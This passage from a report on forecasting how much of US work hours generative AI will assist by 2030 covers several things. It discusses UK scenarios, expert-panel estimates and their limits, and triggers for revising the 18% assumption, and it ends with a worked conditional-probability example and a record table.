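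The 2026 update has six uncertainties: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labor displacement, and global cooperation. Labor displacement used to be part of adoption, but the team split them to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what it does to jobs, which is also the distinction between panelists B and C.

The five new scenarios cover three speeds of AI progress. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" assume the same speed, but people remain involved in most tasks and many new roles appear in "Augmented Growth", while AI displaces people from most tasks in "Transformation Economy". Two scenarios with slower progress differ in a similar way. This fits the finding by Karger and colleagues that economists disagree mainly about AI's effects.

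The report explicitly leaves out the likelihood of each scenario. Probabilities would be hard to add afterwards because the scenarios can overlap and one can turn into another, so the probabilities need not add up to 100%. The vote doesn't measure likelihood either, since an unlikely scenario can be very informative.

This is enough for checking whether a policy would fail badly in some plausible future, but a labor department deciding how much to spend on training also needs to know how likely each scenario is. It could rewrite the scenarios so that they don't overlap, then ask a panel for the probability of each and the share of assisted hours in each. Applying the American economists' 8.0%, 12.9% and 24.2% to the UK's three speeds would be a poor substitute, because the definitions of progress differ.

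The UK scenarios also assume no new intervention by the UK government, so that departments can test policies against them. The panel's 18% already includes the effects of whatever policies the panelists expected, so a planner who starts from 18% and adds the effect of a new training program may count part of that effect twice.

### When to ask again

Broad expert opinion about AI has moved slowly on average, even in a period of fast progress. In nine months, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's mean rating of AI's importance rose by only 0.20 levels among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. Of the 264 people whose answers the Forecasting Research Institute could match to their earlier ones, 74% changed their rating by no more than one level, 15% raised it further and 11% lowered it further.

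Much of the individual movement therefore canceled out. Some people may have drawn opposite conclusions from the same news, and others may answer differently on different days. The organizer could measure this day-to-day variation by repeating a few questions after two weeks, when little has happened. Without such a check, a planner shouldn't read much into a small change in a panel's average. Asking about an assumption like this one once a year seems enough unless something important happens in between.

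News about AI capabilities is often a poor reason to revise an assumption about the economy. In February 2026, the panel's experts considered rapid progress more likely than participants in the study by Karger and colleagues did, but the two groups' economic forecasts hardly differed. A planner who sees a new record on a software test should first revisit assumptions about software work.

A good trigger is an event that could plausibly happen and would change the forecast a lot if it did. Trees of conditional questions can help find such events. The Forecasting Research Institute experimented with these trees between May 2022 and October 2023, including a set on AI.

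Suppose a planner sees a 40% chance that AI will assist more than 20% of work hours in 2030. The planner also sees a 30% chance that the share will pass 10% by the end of 2027, and would then raise the 40% to 70%. If the share doesn't pass 10%, the chance should fall to:

(0.40 − 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.70 ≈ 0.27

Either result changes the forecast considerably, so this is worth watching, unlike an event that would only move the forecast from 40% to 41%.

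For assisted work hours, the planner can set limits for the measured share, which The FRED Blog puts at 6.3% for the second quarter of 2026. The share has recently grown by about a third a year. At that rate it will be between 7.5% and 10.5% at the end of 2027, so a value outside those limits would be a surprise. If it is below 7.5%, it will have to grow by more than a third a year to reach 18% by the end of 2030. If it is above 10.5%, it will be on course for about 30%. Single quarters can be erratic, so the planner should wait until the share has been past a limit for two quarters in a row before acting on it.

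A change in the data source should also prompt a new estimate. The baseline has been corrected, so the 18% figure is already due for one.

### A record for the work-hours assumption

The planner should write all this down next to the number and keep old versions when it changes. In the record below, the scenario values and triggers are the planner's choices, and the other entries are real.

| Entry | Work hours assisted by generative AI |
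|---|---|
| Question | What percentage of US work hours in 2030 will the St. Louis survey, or a similar study, estimate as assisted by generative AI? |
| Panel | Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 339 of whom took part in its first three surveys |
| Date | Autumn 2025; published November 10, 2025 |
| Baseline shown | 2.0%; the corrected figure for late 2024 is 4.1% |
| First estimates | Median 18%; middle half of the experts' central estimates 9–30% |
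| Final estimates | None; the experts answered in a single round |
| Range | 7.3–34.6%, the middle half of the pooled distribution |
| Conditions | None; the forecast allows for any speed of AI progress and any policy |
| Second opinion | Economists in the study by Karger and colleagues: 10.1% overall; 8.0%, 12.9% and 24.2% with slow, moderate and rapid progress |
| Latest measurement | 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026 |
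| Values in the scenarios | 18%, with further scenarios at 7% and 35% |
| Check together with | Number of office jobs; hours spent checking AI output |
| Triggers for revision | Above 10.5% in two consecutive quarters before 2028; below 7.5% in the last two quarters of 2027; a change in the survey's questions or a large revision of its past figures |
| Status | Due for a new estimate because of the corrected baseline |
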